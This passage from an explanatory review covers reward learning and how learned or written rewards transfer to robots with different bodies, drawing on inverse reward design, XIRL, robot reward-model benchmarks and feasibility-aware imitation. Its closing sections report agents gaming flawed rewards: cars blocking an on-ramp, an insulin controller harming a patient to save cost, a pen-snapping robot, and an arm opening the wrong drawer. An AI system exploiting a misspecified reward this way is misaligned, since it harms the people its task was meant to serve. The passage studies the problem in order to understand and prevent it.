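All these results assume the environments share the same states and actions, so they can cover a robot with worn wheels or a heavier arm, but not a direct transfer from a hand to a gripper.

The guarantees of Villin and colleagues also require the features to capture everything the goal depends on. If the features leave out something relevant, such as whether a pen breaks, no choice of weights is correct. The experiments avoided this problem by giving every state-action pair its own feature, which is practical only in small worlds.

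The expert must also be close to optimal, with a known degree of randomness. If it makes systematic mistakes, the learned reward reflects them, and the bound on the transfer loss gains a term proportional to the expert's shortfall from optimal. More demonstrations don't remove this term. A wrong guess about the randomness has a similar effect, which grows with the square of the error, so a guess that is off by 20 percent can add up to four times as much loss as one that is off by 10 percent. The theory doesn't cover an expert that always takes the best action, because its choices don't show how much better that action is.

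### A written reward as evidence

A designer usually writes a reward with particular environments in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue in *Inverse Reward Design* that an agent should treat the written reward as evidence about the goal, interpreted in light of the environment it was written for. They compare this to conversation, where "some of the apples are red" usually suggests that not all of them are.

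"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests the reward on maps with only dirt and grass, and it works. The robot later comes across lava, which she never thought about, so her reward gives lava an arbitrary value. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight through the lava.

The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behavior in the training environment $\tilde M$. If $w^*$ are the true weights and $\tilde w$ the written ones, then

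$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \exp\!\big(\beta\; \mathbb{E}[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\,]\big),$$

where $\xi$ is a run by an agent that optimizes $\tilde w$ in $\tilde M$, and $\beta$ reflects how good the designer is at writing rewards. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work out which true weights are plausible. Since the training maps had no lava, every weight for lava would have led to the same behavior there, so the written reward is no evidence about lava at all.

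Uncertainty alone doesn't protect the robot. Suppose each dirt cell subtracts 1 point and the written weight for lava is 0. A shortcut crosses three dirt cells and one lava cell, while a detour crosses six dirt cells. Taken literally, these weights give the shortcut −3 and the detour −6, so the robot takes the shortcut. If it instead considers all lava weights from −10 to 10 equally likely and maximizes expected reward, it still takes the shortcut, because the average lava weight is 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst plausible weights. The shortcut then scores −13, and the robot takes the detour.

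In simulated grids, this robot entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally. When two sensors that had always given matching readings in training gave conflicting readings for lava, the robot headed for a target that both detected. The task was harder when a classifier first labeled every cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mislabel lava as a target.

The same caution would keep the robot away from an unfamiliar pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest the robot could ask the designer in such cases. The method also fails if none of its candidate rewards is close to the true one, and it doesn't account for designers who repeatedly make the same kind of mistake.

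These experiments changed only the terrain, but $\tilde M$ also includes the dynamics, so the reasoning extends to a new body. In the slipping robot example, any penalty above 0.16 would have produced the same choice on the robot it was written for, so the specified penalty of 0.2 is mainly evidence that the true penalty is above 0.16. The robot with worn wheels would need to know whether the true penalty is also above 0.48, so it has good reason to ask before taking 0.2 literally.

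### Writing a separate reward for each environment

Designers often adjust a reward until it works in several environments, but a change that fixes one can break another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) instead ask the designer for a separate reward in each environment. They treat each reward as evidence in the way described above and multiply the probabilities to find the rewards that best explain all the designer's choices.

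Thirty people tried this on grids with different terrains, and 60 tried it on a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person, a vase and a table. Participants used sliders to set the weights, once for each environment separately and once for all of them together. Setting the weights separately took 51.4 percent less time on average, and participants rated it much easier. The resulting rewards also lost 69.8 percent less value in new environments.

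Part of this gain could have come from treating the rewards as evidence rather than from having people write them separately. Ratner and colleagues tested this by applying the same inference to the rewards that people had written for all the environments together. The inference improved those rewards on the grids, but the separately written ones still did significantly better.

In further tests on grids with five terrains in total, the method's advantage was clearest when each environment contained three or four of them. When every environment contained all five, people had to weigh all the terrains against each other each time, and the two methods performed about the same. Environments where few rewards produced the right path were harder for participants, but the rewards they wrote there carried over better, because fewer incorrect rewards also produced that path.

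The participants had an easier job than a real designer because the researchers showed them the path the robot should take. Writing a separate reward for each environment also provides no evidence about terrain that appears in none of them. Ratner and colleagues planned with the average of the plausible rewards, so their robot would have had no particular reason to avoid new terrain such as lava.

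## Experiments that give a learned reward to a different agent or robot

The guarantees in the previous section apply mainly to small worlds whose states can be listed. A real robot's state takes many numbers to describe, or arrives as video, so researchers usually train a neural network to compute the reward. They can then test that reward by giving it to a second agent with a different body or surroundings and scoring that agent by the true reward.

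### Separating the goal from the training environment

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained a classifier and an agent against each other. The classifier tries to tell the expert's steps from the agent's, and the agent tries to make its steps look like the expert's. If the agent has policy $\pi$, the classifier's estimate that a step came from the expert is

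$$D = \frac{e^{f}}{e^{f} + \pi(a\mid s)},$$

where a neural network computes $f$. The agent's reward is $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which works out to $f - \log \pi(a\mid s)$. The second part keeps the agent's behavior somewhat random, so $f$ does the work of the reward. Training alternates between improving the classifier and improving the agent.

If training succeeds completely, the agent behaves like the expert and the classifier does no better than chance. $D$ is then one half everywhere, so $f = \log \pi(a\mid s)$, and the learned reward is little more than a copy of the expert's policy. The expert in the previous section chose action $a$ 73 percent of the time and $b$ 27 percent, so $f$ would be −0.31 for $a$ and −1.31 for $b$. Those numbers would stay the same in a new body, even if $a$ and $b$ swapped effects.

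Fu and colleagues therefore split $f$ into two parts:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

The terms with $h$ have the form of potential-based shaping, so they can account for how the expert's choices depended on the training environment. The new agent receives only $g$, which may depend on the state but not on the action, because shaping attached to actions misled the agent with the swapped body earlier.

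They proved that this restriction is enough under three conditions: the true reward depends only on the state, the learned state-only reward reproduces the expert's policy exactly, and the training environment links all the states. The two rewards then differ only by a constant, so the learned one works under any dynamics. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.

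The links matter, for example, when a robot has to alternate between a table and a shelf, so no state leads to both places. With a discount factor of 0.9, we can add 9 to the reward in every table state and subtract 10 in every shelf state. The changes cancel over each round trip, since 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, so the robot behaves as before. But a new robot that could stay at the table would earn 9 extra points for each step it stayed there, whatever the task was.

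### A robot that loses two legs

In one test, an agent had to reach a target in a small maze whose opening moved to the other side after training. Only the version of the method whose reward depended on state alone consistently led the new agent to the target. Rewards that also depended on actions encouraged it to take the old route, which a wall now blocked.

In the other test, Fu and colleagues changed the robot's body. A simulated four-legged robot, called an ant, had learned to run forward. They then shrank and disabled its two front legs and trained it again on the learned reward.

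| What the disabled robot used | Average score over five runs |
|---|---|
| The true reward | 315.5 |
| Their state-only reward | 130.3 |
| A state-only reward from an earlier adversarial method | −43.4 |
| A policy copied from the intact expert | −58.8 |

The copied policy had been nearly optimal on the intact body but could not move the disabled one forward. With the state-only reward, the disabled robot learned to turn toward its destination and crawl on its hind legs, although the intact robot had run sideways. This is good evidence that the goal carried over, because no demonstration contained that movement. The earlier adversarial method is a weaker comparison, since it had done poorly even with the intact robot.

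The new policy still earned only 41 percent of what the robot could earn by training on the true reward. Some of the gap may come from the transfer and some from the learned reward being harder to train on, but we can't tell from the scores alone how much each contributes.

Restricting the reward to states can also lower performance. On a simulated running task where nothing changed between learning and testing, the state-only version scored 892, compared with 1,840 for the unrestricted version and 1,811 for the expert. This is probably because the true reward in that task depends partly on actions. Many real goals do too, such as saving energy or handling an object gently. A year later, *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) went back to rewards that depend on both states and actions.

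 It learns a shaping term alongside the reward, so it relies on training, and not on a restriction, to keep the two apart.

The method also needs a compact description of the state, such as the robot's position and joint angles. Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024) point out in *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* that this rules out learning from video, which is often the only record a robot has of a person doing the task.

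### Learning one reward from several bodies

XIRL, the method of Zakka and colleagues from the first section, learns from video alone and trains on several bodies together. It trains an *encoder* $\phi$, a network that turns each video frame into a list of 32 numbers called an *embedding*. The encoder is meant to give similar embeddings to frames at the same stage of the task, whichever body they show.

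Nobody labels the stages. The training signal, called *temporal cycle-consistency*, comes from going from one video to another and back:

1. Pick frame $t$ of one video, with embedding $V_i^t$, and compare it with every frame $V_j^k$ of a second video. Average the second video's embeddings, giving closer frames more weight:

$$\tilde V = \sum_k \alpha_k V_j^k, \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{e^{-\lVert V_i^t - V_j^k\rVert^2}}{\sum_{k'} e^{-\lVert V_i^t - V_j^{k'}\rVert^2}}.$$

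2. Compare $\tilde V$ with every frame of the first video in the same way. This gives each frame $k$ a weight $\beta_k$, and the average position is $\mu = \sum_k \beta_k k$.
3. Adjust the encoder to reduce the error $(\mu - t)^2$.

Suppose frame 30 of a video shows a hand carrying pens toward a cup. If the encoder matches it to frames of a gripper carrying a pen in another video, matching those frames back to the first video should lead to a frame near 30. If it leads to frame 50, the squared error is 400. The encoder can reduce such errors by responding to how far the task has advanced.

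The *goal embedding* $g$ is the average embedding of the last frames of all the videos. The reward is the negative squared distance to it,

$$r(s) = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\lVert \phi(s) - g\rVert^2,$$

where $\kappa$ keeps the numbers in a convenient range. The reward rises toward zero as the scene comes to resemble a finished task.

Zakka and colleagues tested this in a flat simulated world where an agent pushes three pieces of debris into a marked zone. The agent's body was a short, medium or long stick, or a round gripper with two movable arms. The long stick can sweep up all the debris at once, while the short stick and the gripper often have to go back for more. On average, the gripper's demonstrations took more than twice as long as the long stick's.

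In each of the four experiments, the encoder learned from three of the bodies, and the fourth then trained on the resulting reward without ever receiving the true one. XIRL's reward worked significantly better than the alternatives, which included a classifier trained to recognize final frames. Sometimes the new body learned faster than it did from the true reward, which gives no credit for getting closer to the debris. In a separate test, videos of people pushing an object were enough to train a simulated robot arm.

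These are fair tests of transfer because the researchers scored the new agents by the share of debris in the zone, not by the learned reward. But three of the bodies are sticks of different lengths. When the medium stick was left out, the encoder had already seen a shorter and a longer one, which makes this an easier test than leaving out the gripper.

The setup also avoids two difficulties, because the last frame of every demonstration showed a finished task, and success looked the same for every body, with all the debris in the zone. If one robot should stack objects and another should line them up, the average of their last frames might match neither result. A reward based on the final picture also can't show whether anything went wrong along the way, so the bucket of paint example from the correspondence section would count as a success if the carpet was out of view.

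### When some of the demonstrations fail

Mattson and colleagues dropped the assumption that every demonstration succeeds. Using the same debris task, they added random actions to the behavior of trained agents to produce runs ranging from complete failure to complete success. They learned rewards from 200 runs by each of three bodies, then used those rewards to train the medium stick.

The researchers compared XIRL with methods that use judgments of quality. One learned a reward from 5,000 comparisons between pairs of runs. Another, XIRL-Buckets, sorted the runs into 18 groups by quality and matched frames only within a group. The researchers measured accuracy by how often each learned reward correctly ranked pairs of the medium stick's recorded runs.

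| Reward learned from | Pairs ranked correctly | How the medium stick did after training |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs, XIRL | 84% | Consistently pushed in all three pieces |
| Mixed runs, XIRL | 75% | Got no piece close to the zone |
| Mixed runs, comparisons | 85% | Much better than XIRL on mixed runs, but worse than on successful ones |
| Mixed runs, XIRL-Buckets | 71% | Slightly worse than with comparisons |

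XIRL's performance collapsed on mixed runs even though the researchers had given it correct pictures of the goal, so the embedding was probably at fault. Cycle-consistency tends to make the encoder match the end of a failed run with the end of a successful one. In a failed run that the researchers examined, the learned reward still rose sharply at the end, apparently because XIRL had learned to recognize the end of a video as well as the end of the task.

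XIRL-Buckets ranked fewer pairs correctly than XIRL on the same mixed runs but trained a far better agent, so the accuracy figures would have been a poor guide to which reward to use. A reward can rank most recorded runs correctly and still be wrong in the few states that matter most for learning.

The reward learned from comparisons also led agents to competently do a slightly different task from the intended one. The reward gave little extra credit after two pieces were in the zone, and agents learned to push in as many as they could at once without returning for the rest. Both of the better methods also had an advantage they wouldn't have in real projects, because the simulated judgments came from the true reward and contained no human mistakes.

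### When the second agent has the same body

A learned reward can fail even when the agent's body and surroundings stay the same. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) changed only the agent's training history.

McKinney and colleagues studied rewards that a network learns alongside an agent. The agent acts, a labeler chooses the better of two short clips of its behavior, the network adjusts its reward to fit the choices, and the agent trains on the new reward. These steps repeat many times. They then froze the reward and used it to train a second agent from scratch.

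In a simulated running task, the researchers varied how much the first agent practiced between rounds of labeling, from one million to eight million steps in total, while keeping the number of labels the same. More practice made the first agent better but the second agent worse, probably because a skilled first agent supplies mostly clips of good running. The reward is then learned from few examples of falling over or getting started, which is where a beginner spends its time.

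A smaller test shows the cause more clearly. Agents earned points for staying in the correct one of two rooms. The first agent mostly stayed in that room, so the reward network was trained on little data from the other one. The network sometimes gave a spot in the other room a higher reward than any spot in the correct room. The researchers computed the second agent's policy directly from the learned reward instead of training it, so lack of skill can't explain why some of these policies earned almost nothing by the true reward. The reward transferred poorly even though the agent's body hadn't changed.

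Averaging the outputs of five reward networks removed the problem in the two-room world. Suppose the right room is worth 1, and one network mistakenly assigns 3 to a corner of the other room while the other four assign it 0. The average for that corner is 0.6, so the agent stays in the right room. Averaging works only if the networks make different mistakes, and all five could share an error if the labels never covered something important.

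A new body can make the same problem worse, because it may reach places that the first body never could and will fail in different ways while it learns. The first agent's good performance shows only that the reward was adequate in the states that agent visited. McKinney and colleagues therefore recommend routinely retraining agents from scratch when testing a reward.

### Looking inside a learned reward

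Another way to check a reward is to find out what it responds to. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained networks to predict the correct reward from examples, which should be easier than inferring it from human behavior. They then measured which parts of the input affected the output and tested their guesses on hand-edited scenes.

In a simple grid, an agent earned 1 point for covering a goal block. A network learned to predict this reward accurately, but it used a different rule. It output about 1 if no goal block was visible and about 0 if one was. The two rules agree in ordinary play because the agent hides the block by standing on it. The network therefore predicted nearly full reward when the researchers deleted the block, and almost none for reaching the first block when they added a second.

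In a world with two goal blocks, agents trained on the learned reward did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward, despite an apparently serious error in the learned reward. The reward values had changed, but reaching a block was still the best choice because it gave about 0, while every other step gave slightly less than 0.

Michaud and colleagues say the error would matter in a world where some object removed all the goal blocks. The learned reward would send the agent to that object, and the agent would earn nothing by the true reward. The rule "no block visible" matches the true reward only if covering a block is the only way to hide it.

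They found a similar shortcut in the video game *Seaquest*, where the network relied heavily on changes in the displayed score. In *Breakout* it relied on the ball instead, because the score there changes one step too late to help. Hiding the score made the learned *Seaquest* reward much noisier, but an agent trained on it still earned 540 points, compared with 934 for an agent trained on the true reward with the score also hidden. With the score visible, the agent trained on the learned reward earned 712 points and the one trained on the true reward earned 1,746.

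Inspecting a learned reward can reveal that it depends on the wrong thing, but can't show by itself whether a new agent will behave badly. That depends on whether the wrong thing stays correlated with the right one in the new body or surroundings. Inspection is most useful when it suggests which change to test next.

### Reward models for real robots

The methods so far learn a separate reward for each task. Many robotics groups now train one *reward model* for many tasks and robots. It takes an instruction and a video and estimates how well the robot is doing. If such a model works for any body, researchers don't have to train a new one when the robot changes.

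Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, trained one on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people. They started from a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text, and taught it in three main ways:

- In successful recordings, it learned to estimate progress as the share of the recording that had passed, so the halfway point counts as 50 percent.
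- It compared two recordings and predicted which one better completed the task. This let it learn from failed attempts, for which progress is hard to label.
- It saw recordings played backward, with progress falling, and recordings paired with the wrong instruction, with progress at zero.

The researchers tested Robometer on recordings from six unfamiliar scenes at three institutions. On average, its rankings matched the correct order 14 percent better than the best earlier models' rankings did, and it was 32 percent better at telling successful runs from poorer ones. In several robot-learning applications, policies that used Robometer succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as those using the best alternative. These practical gains are large, but checking Robometer's own judgments takes a separate test.

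### Credit for failed attempts

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces RRM-Bench-1K, a benchmark of 1,117 videos covering 52 tasks and five kinds of robot, three single-arm and two dual-arm. Trained policies controlled the robots, so the failures arose naturally. Annotators marked when the robot completed or undid each part of a task, so the resulting *task state* can fall as well as rise.

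The researchers tested 27 models as judges: 19 specialized reward models, seven general vision-language models and one general decision model. To measure *false credit*, they counted how many of 34 failed attempts received a final score at least as high as the median for completed attempts at the same task. In these failures, the robot either made the right sort of movement without the required effect or broke a condition such as where an object should go.

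| Judge | False credit | Agreement with elapsed time | Detection of setbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flora-Rewarder | 3% | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6% | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| Robometer | 9% | 0.83 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| VLAC-Cut | 50% | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| VLAC-8B | 72% | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| A clock that ignores the video | 100% | 1.00 | 0 |

The third and fourth columns have a maximum of 1. The third shows how closely scores rise with time in successful attempts, a common test of reward models. The fourth combines the share of setbacks a judge detects with the share of its alarms that are correct. The clock scores 1 in the third column without using any information about the robot. It also gives every attempt the same final score, so it would give failures as much credit as successes.

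The best judges rarely score these failures as successes, but there were only 34 attempts, so an error rate of 3 percent is a single mistake. Their final scores also help in choosing among attempts. All of the attempts that Robometer ranked in the top tenth were fully complete, compared with 47 percent of attempts chosen at random. This helps explain how Robometer can improve robot learning even though it is weak at detecting setbacks, since choosing good recordings requires only a sensible ranking of whole attempts.

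### The right movement toward the wrong place

The judges had more trouble when a robot skillfully put an object in the wrong place. The benchmark contains 54 moments at which the task state got worse for this reason. General vision-language models that saw the whole video lowered their score at no more than 6 percent of these moments. When the same models compared two neighboring frames, they reported a setback at 4 to 35 percent of them, hardly more often than they did in general. In one video, a robot dropped a product into the wrong basket, and Claude Opus 5.5 raised its estimate to full completion.

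Drops and failed releases were much easier to notice. At those moments, the general models reported setbacks 10 to 36 percentage points more often than usual. Specialized models did better than the general ones on wrong placements, but none caught more than half.

A dropped object looks like a failure whatever the task is, but a careful placement looks like progress unless the judge checks the destination against the instruction. These judges are therefore better at detecting capability failures than at detecting that a robot is competently doing something else. This is a serious weakness if they are used to detect a silent change of meaning. For the same reason, they would find it hard to detect the error in the first section's robots, which kept fetching the usual object.

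### Scores that follow the clock

Step-by-step scores also tended to track elapsed time more closely than progress on the task. Liang, Lin and colleagues looked at 131 attempts that lost progress at some point or never completed the task. For 17 of the 27 judges, scores matched elapsed time better than progress in most of these attempts. This was true in 75 percent of the attempts for Robometer and 39 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol.

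The training labels are a plausible cause. When progress is labeled as the fraction of a successful recording that has passed, a model can do well by estimating how late it is in the recording. Robometer's reversed recordings and comparisons should discourage this, but they evidently don't prevent it. XIRL had a similar problem on mixed runs, where it treated the end of a failed video much like the end of a successful one.

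In one video, a robot was putting books on a shelf when it knocked the shelf off the table, which undid all its work. Of the nine judges whose scores the researchers plotted, five had scores that fell almost to zero, while two had scores that ended higher than before the accident. Robometer did comparatively well at such moments and detected 55 percent of the 66 setbacks in which the robot lost progress. But the setbacks came from only seven attempts, so the percentage could easily be different in another set.

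Another weakness appeared when the camera couldn't see the task. When comparing neighboring frames in such videos, six of the seven general models still labeled 55 to 99 percent of the steps as progress. Their instructions let them choose only progress or a setback, and the specialized models had no "can't tell" option either. A new body can create this problem by blocking the old camera's view or carrying its camera in a different place.

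These tests measure the judges' scores, not the behavior of robots trained on them. The grid with two goal blocks showed that a wrong score doesn't always produce wrong behavior. But a policy trained hard against a learned reward will tend to learn behavior that the reward wrongly scores highly, so errors in the scores are a greater risk when the scores guide training than when they are only used to sort recordings.

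### Whether the judges work on unfamiliar bodies

*FailBench* comes closer to testing judges across different robots. It combines 2,197 attempts from 14 collections, 12 of them recorded on real robots, and models judge only whether each attempt succeeded. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the 13 models tested, had a *balanced accuracy* (the average of its accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures) of 77 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent. More recent models may do better.

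All five detectors given extra training on robot failures generalized worse than the models they were built from. A detector trained on one laboratory's recordings may learn details of that laboratory's cameras, tasks and robot failures that don't apply elsewhere.

The type of evidence affected the models' scores more than the robot or the kind of task did. Models judged well when the video showed which object had moved, but none scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks that depended on whether two parts had made contact. When the evidence was unclear, they tended to report success. Cropping the video to the important area raised the best model's score by about 2 points. A new gripper that hides the point of contact could therefore make a model's judgments less reliable, even if the model identifies the task correctly.

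None of these headline results isolates the effect of a new body. Robometer was tested in six unfamiliar scenes, but its averages don't separate the effect of a new robot from that of a new room, camera or objects. RRM-Bench-1K combines the results for its five kinds of robot, so a judge could work well on four and badly on the fifth without the totals showing it. The collections in FailBench differ in robot, task, camera and labeling, so a gap between two of them can't be attributed to the robot. The RoboReward tests mentioned in the first section found uneven accuracy across robot bodies, which is a reason not to rely on averages.

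A cleaner test would copy the design of XIRL's debris experiments on real robots. Researchers would leave one robot out of the judge's training, record it and a familiar robot doing the same tasks in the same scene, and report the judge's errors on each robot separately. They would also need to include competent attempts at the wrong task, which current judges are most likely to miss.

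## When the new agent can do less, or more, than the one that supplied the goal

Robots with different bodies rarely have the same abilities. A weaker robot may be unable to do what the demonstrator did, while a stronger one may satisfy a specification in ways its designer never considered.

### Demonstrations the learner can't follow

Cao, Hao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Feasibility to Imitate Demonstrators with Different Dynamics*, give the example of a robot arm that puts a book in the empty part of a shelf. With seven working joints, the arm can go over or around the books already there, but with three it can move only within one plane, so it can only go over them. If the three-joint arm copies a route around the books as closely as it can, it may hit them.

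Their method gives each demonstration a *feasibility* score. A learning algorithm first trains the weaker arm to stay as close as possible to the demonstrated states, with no other goal. The remaining gap, $D$, is the sum of the distances between the arm's states and the demonstrator's, with later steps counting for less. The score is then

$$w = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D - D_{\min}}{\sigma}\right),$$

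where $D_{\min}$ is the smallest gap for any demonstration and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the score falls. With $\sigma = 1$, gaps of 0, 1 and 4 give scores of 1, 0.37 and 0.02. When the arm later learns the task by imitation, it sees the high-scoring demonstrations more often. The scores are relative, so the best demonstration always gets a 1, even if the arm can't follow any of them.

Cao and colleagues tested their method on a real robot arm, using 43 demonstrations with seven joints and five with three joints. It succeeded significantly more often than the alternatives, which included an earlier feasibility score. It also did best on average in four simulated walking and swimming tasks, although in two of them its lead over the earlier score could have been due to chance.

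A robot can also judge feasibility from its own experience. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (Takebayashi, Perantoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a network learns to reconstruct the movements that the robot has made so far. If the network reconstructs a demonstrated movement badly, the robot has probably never done anything similar, so that movement gets a low weight. The weights change as the robot learns. Early in training, movements that it hasn't learned yet get low weights, much like movements it can never make. In one simulation, the average weight of feasible demonstrations rose from 0.14 after 100 rounds of training to 0.92 after 3,000, while that of infeasible ones rose from 0.02 to 0.14.

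Takebayashi and colleagues tested the method on a four-legged robot that had to walk to an object and pick it up. The human demonstrations deliberately included fast reaches and steep tilts that would be difficult for the robot. The real robot succeeded in 70 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 10 to 30 percent for two methods that didn't estimate feasibility. One of those methods showed an obvious capability failure in simulation, where it tilted the robot so far that its gripper pressed against the ground and couldn't close.

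### Telling the demonstrator

Researchers can help people give demonstrations that a robot can follow, instead of discarding the infeasible ones. In *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback*, Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2026) asked 15 people to demonstrate two tasks with a handheld tool shaped like the robot's gripper. Using a model of the robot, they predicted how closely it could follow each movement. Some participants saw the prediction on a screen afterward, some felt the handle vibrate whenever they did something the robot couldn't, and some had both.

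When demonstrators received both kinds of feedback, robots trained on their demonstrations traced a circle in 88 percent of trials, compared with 26.7 percent without feedback. In a task where the robot had to move a peg past an obstacle and insert it, success rose from 0 to 90 percent. Everyone demonstrated without feedback first, so practice may account for some of the gain.

The method also left infeasible movements out of training, but this mattered only when data was scarce. With the first half of the demonstrations, leaving them out raised success from 32 to 76 percent on the peg task and from 36 to 64 percent on the circle. With all the demonstrations, success rose only from 88 to 90 percent on the peg task and stayed at 88 percent on the circle. Most participants had probably adapted to the robot by the later demonstrations, which left few infeasible movements to remove.

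### A safety step the learner can't copy

In the bookshelf example, discarding the routes around the books loses nothing, because the routes over them serve the same goal. But sometimes the infeasible part of a demonstration is the only evidence for part of the goal.

Suppose a tall robot carries hot pans from a stove to a table. A safety gate keeps a toddler out of the kitchen. In 45 of 50 demonstrations, the gate starts open, and the robot closes it before touching the pan. In the other five, the gate is already closed. A shorter robot can carry the pan but can't reach the latch.

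If the first 45 demonstrations each have a gap of 5 and the last five each have a gap of 0, each of the first 45 gets a score of 0.007. Although those 45 are 90 percent of the demonstrations, they make up only about 6 percent of the shorter robot's training data. Almost nothing in that data connects the gate with the pan, so the robot will probably carry the pan whether or not the gate is open.

Suppose the owner assigns a value of 1 to a delivered pan and a penalty of 10 to carrying one past an open gate. With the gate open, the shorter robot's best choice is to leave the pan on the stove, which is worth 0. If it delivers the pan instead, the result is worth −9, so the transfer loss is 9. The robot doesn't drop the pan or bump into anything, and anyone who checks only the table will count the delivery as a success.

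Scoring individual steps doesn't solve this. Takahashi and colleagues remove short infeasible stretches of a demonstration and keep the rest, which here could mean removing the gate and keeping the pan. Feedback could make things worse if the handle vibrates each time a person demonstrates the gate, and the person stops demonstrating it as a result. Feedback would help if the person understood the problem and demonstrated waiting for someone to close the gate.

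The learner could instead use all 50 demonstrations as evidence about the goal, even if it can't copy most of them. Using inverse reinforcement learning, it could infer that closing the gate was worth the extra time. But the tall robot never had to choose between carrying the pan past an open gate and not carrying it at all, so its behavior doesn't show which is worse. Losing an ability can therefore force a choice that the demonstrations don't cover. Similarly, in the first section, the agent's mistaken ranking of B and C began to matter when outcome A became unavailable.

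### New abilities add new options

Cao and colleagues leave open the case in which the demonstrator is more restricted than the learner. A seven-jointed arm can follow everything a three-jointed arm does, so every demonstration gets a score of 1, even if the seven-jointed arm could take a much shorter route. Copying the demonstrations then leaves some of that arm's ability unused but is unlikely to do harm.

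A reward can lead to worse results because the stronger agent searches for whatever scores highest. Let $B$ be the set of behaviors the old agent could produce and $B'$ the larger set available to the new one. For a written reward $\hat r$,

$$\max_{b \in B'} \hat r(b) \;\ge\; \max_{b \in B} \hat r(b),$$

because the new agent can still do everything the old one could. No such inequality holds for the intended reward of the behavior that the agent chooses. The designer may have checked that $\hat r$ ranks the behaviors in $B$ sensibly, but had no reason to check the others.

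Suppose a robot's owner wants usable pens, and the robot gets one point for each object a camera counts in a cup. With five pens on the table, a robot with a weak gripper does best by putting all five in the cup. A robot with a stronger gripper can also try to snap every pen in half, which gives ten objects and ten points if it works and no points if it doesn't.

| Chance that snapping works | Choice with the higher expected score | Expected score | Usable pens in the cup |
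|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Carry the pens | 5 | 5 |
| 49% | Carry the pens | 5 | 5 |
| 51% | Snap the pens | 5.1 | 0 |
| 90% | Snap the pens | 9 | 0 |

Between the first two rows, the robot becomes much better at snapping pens, but its behavior doesn't change. After a further gain of two percentage points, the owner gets no value at all, though the score barely changes. Gradual improvement in skill can therefore abruptly change what the robot does.

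In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt made an early systematic study of this problem. They trained agents on nine flawed rewards in four simulated environments and varied the agents' network size, action precision, observation noise and training time. More capable agents often scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on the true one. In some cases, once the network passed a certain size, the agent behaved in a qualitatively different way and the true reward fell sharply.

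Two of these four changes, more precise actions and clearer observations, improve an agent's body. A better motor or camera could therefore expose an existing flaw in a reward even if the learning algorithm stayed the same.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) later used the same environments in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* and described what the flawed rewards lead to. In one, an agent controls self-driving cars on a highway and is rewarded for high average speed. The cars learn to block the on-ramp, which keeps other vehicles off the highway and the average speed high. In another, the agent gives insulin to a simulated patient under a reward that puts too much weight on treatment cost, and it sacrifices the patient's health to save money.

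### Better at opening both drawers

A learned reward can have the same kind of flaw. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle of several drawers, using scores from Robometer, the reward model from the previous section. Before this training, the arm opened the middle drawer in 17.2 percent of trials, and in 14.1 percent it failed but pulled the upper drawer further open. In most of the rest it accomplished little.

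They compared this with training on the simulator's own signal, which measures progress on the task. A robot's camera can't provide that signal, but the comparison shows what the same training achieves with a correct reward. They also ran the trained policies on a real arm.

| Reward used in training | Change in success, simulation | Change in wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
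|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | – | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's own signal | +13.9 points | +1.6 points | 20.0% | 10.0% |

After training on Robometer's scores, the real arm opened the wrong drawer more often than the right one. Training with the simulator's signal produced slightly more successes and few additional errors, so greater skill alone doesn't explain why the arm opened the wrong drawer.

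In the usual test of accuracy, Robometer was given a random success and a random failure from before training, and it scored the success higher 85 percent of the time. But most failures were easy to recognize because little had happened in them. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54 percent of the time, which is close to chance.

Training made both outcomes more common because both scored far above average. Luo and colleagues explain this with a standard result about training that penalizes a policy for moving away from its initial behavior. In a simplified form, the new frequency of outcome $c$ is

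$$p(c) \;\propto\; p_0(c)\, e^{r_c/\beta},$$

where $p_0(c)$ is its frequency before training, $r_c$ is its average score and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Successes scored 0.64 on average, wrong drawers 0.61 and all trials together 0.32, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. With $\beta = 0.5$, the formula predicts that successes rise from 17 to 30 percent and wrong drawers from 14 to 23 percent. The measured results were about 27 and 25 percent. The two outcomes grow together, at the expense of attempts in which the arm did little, even though successes score slightly higher.

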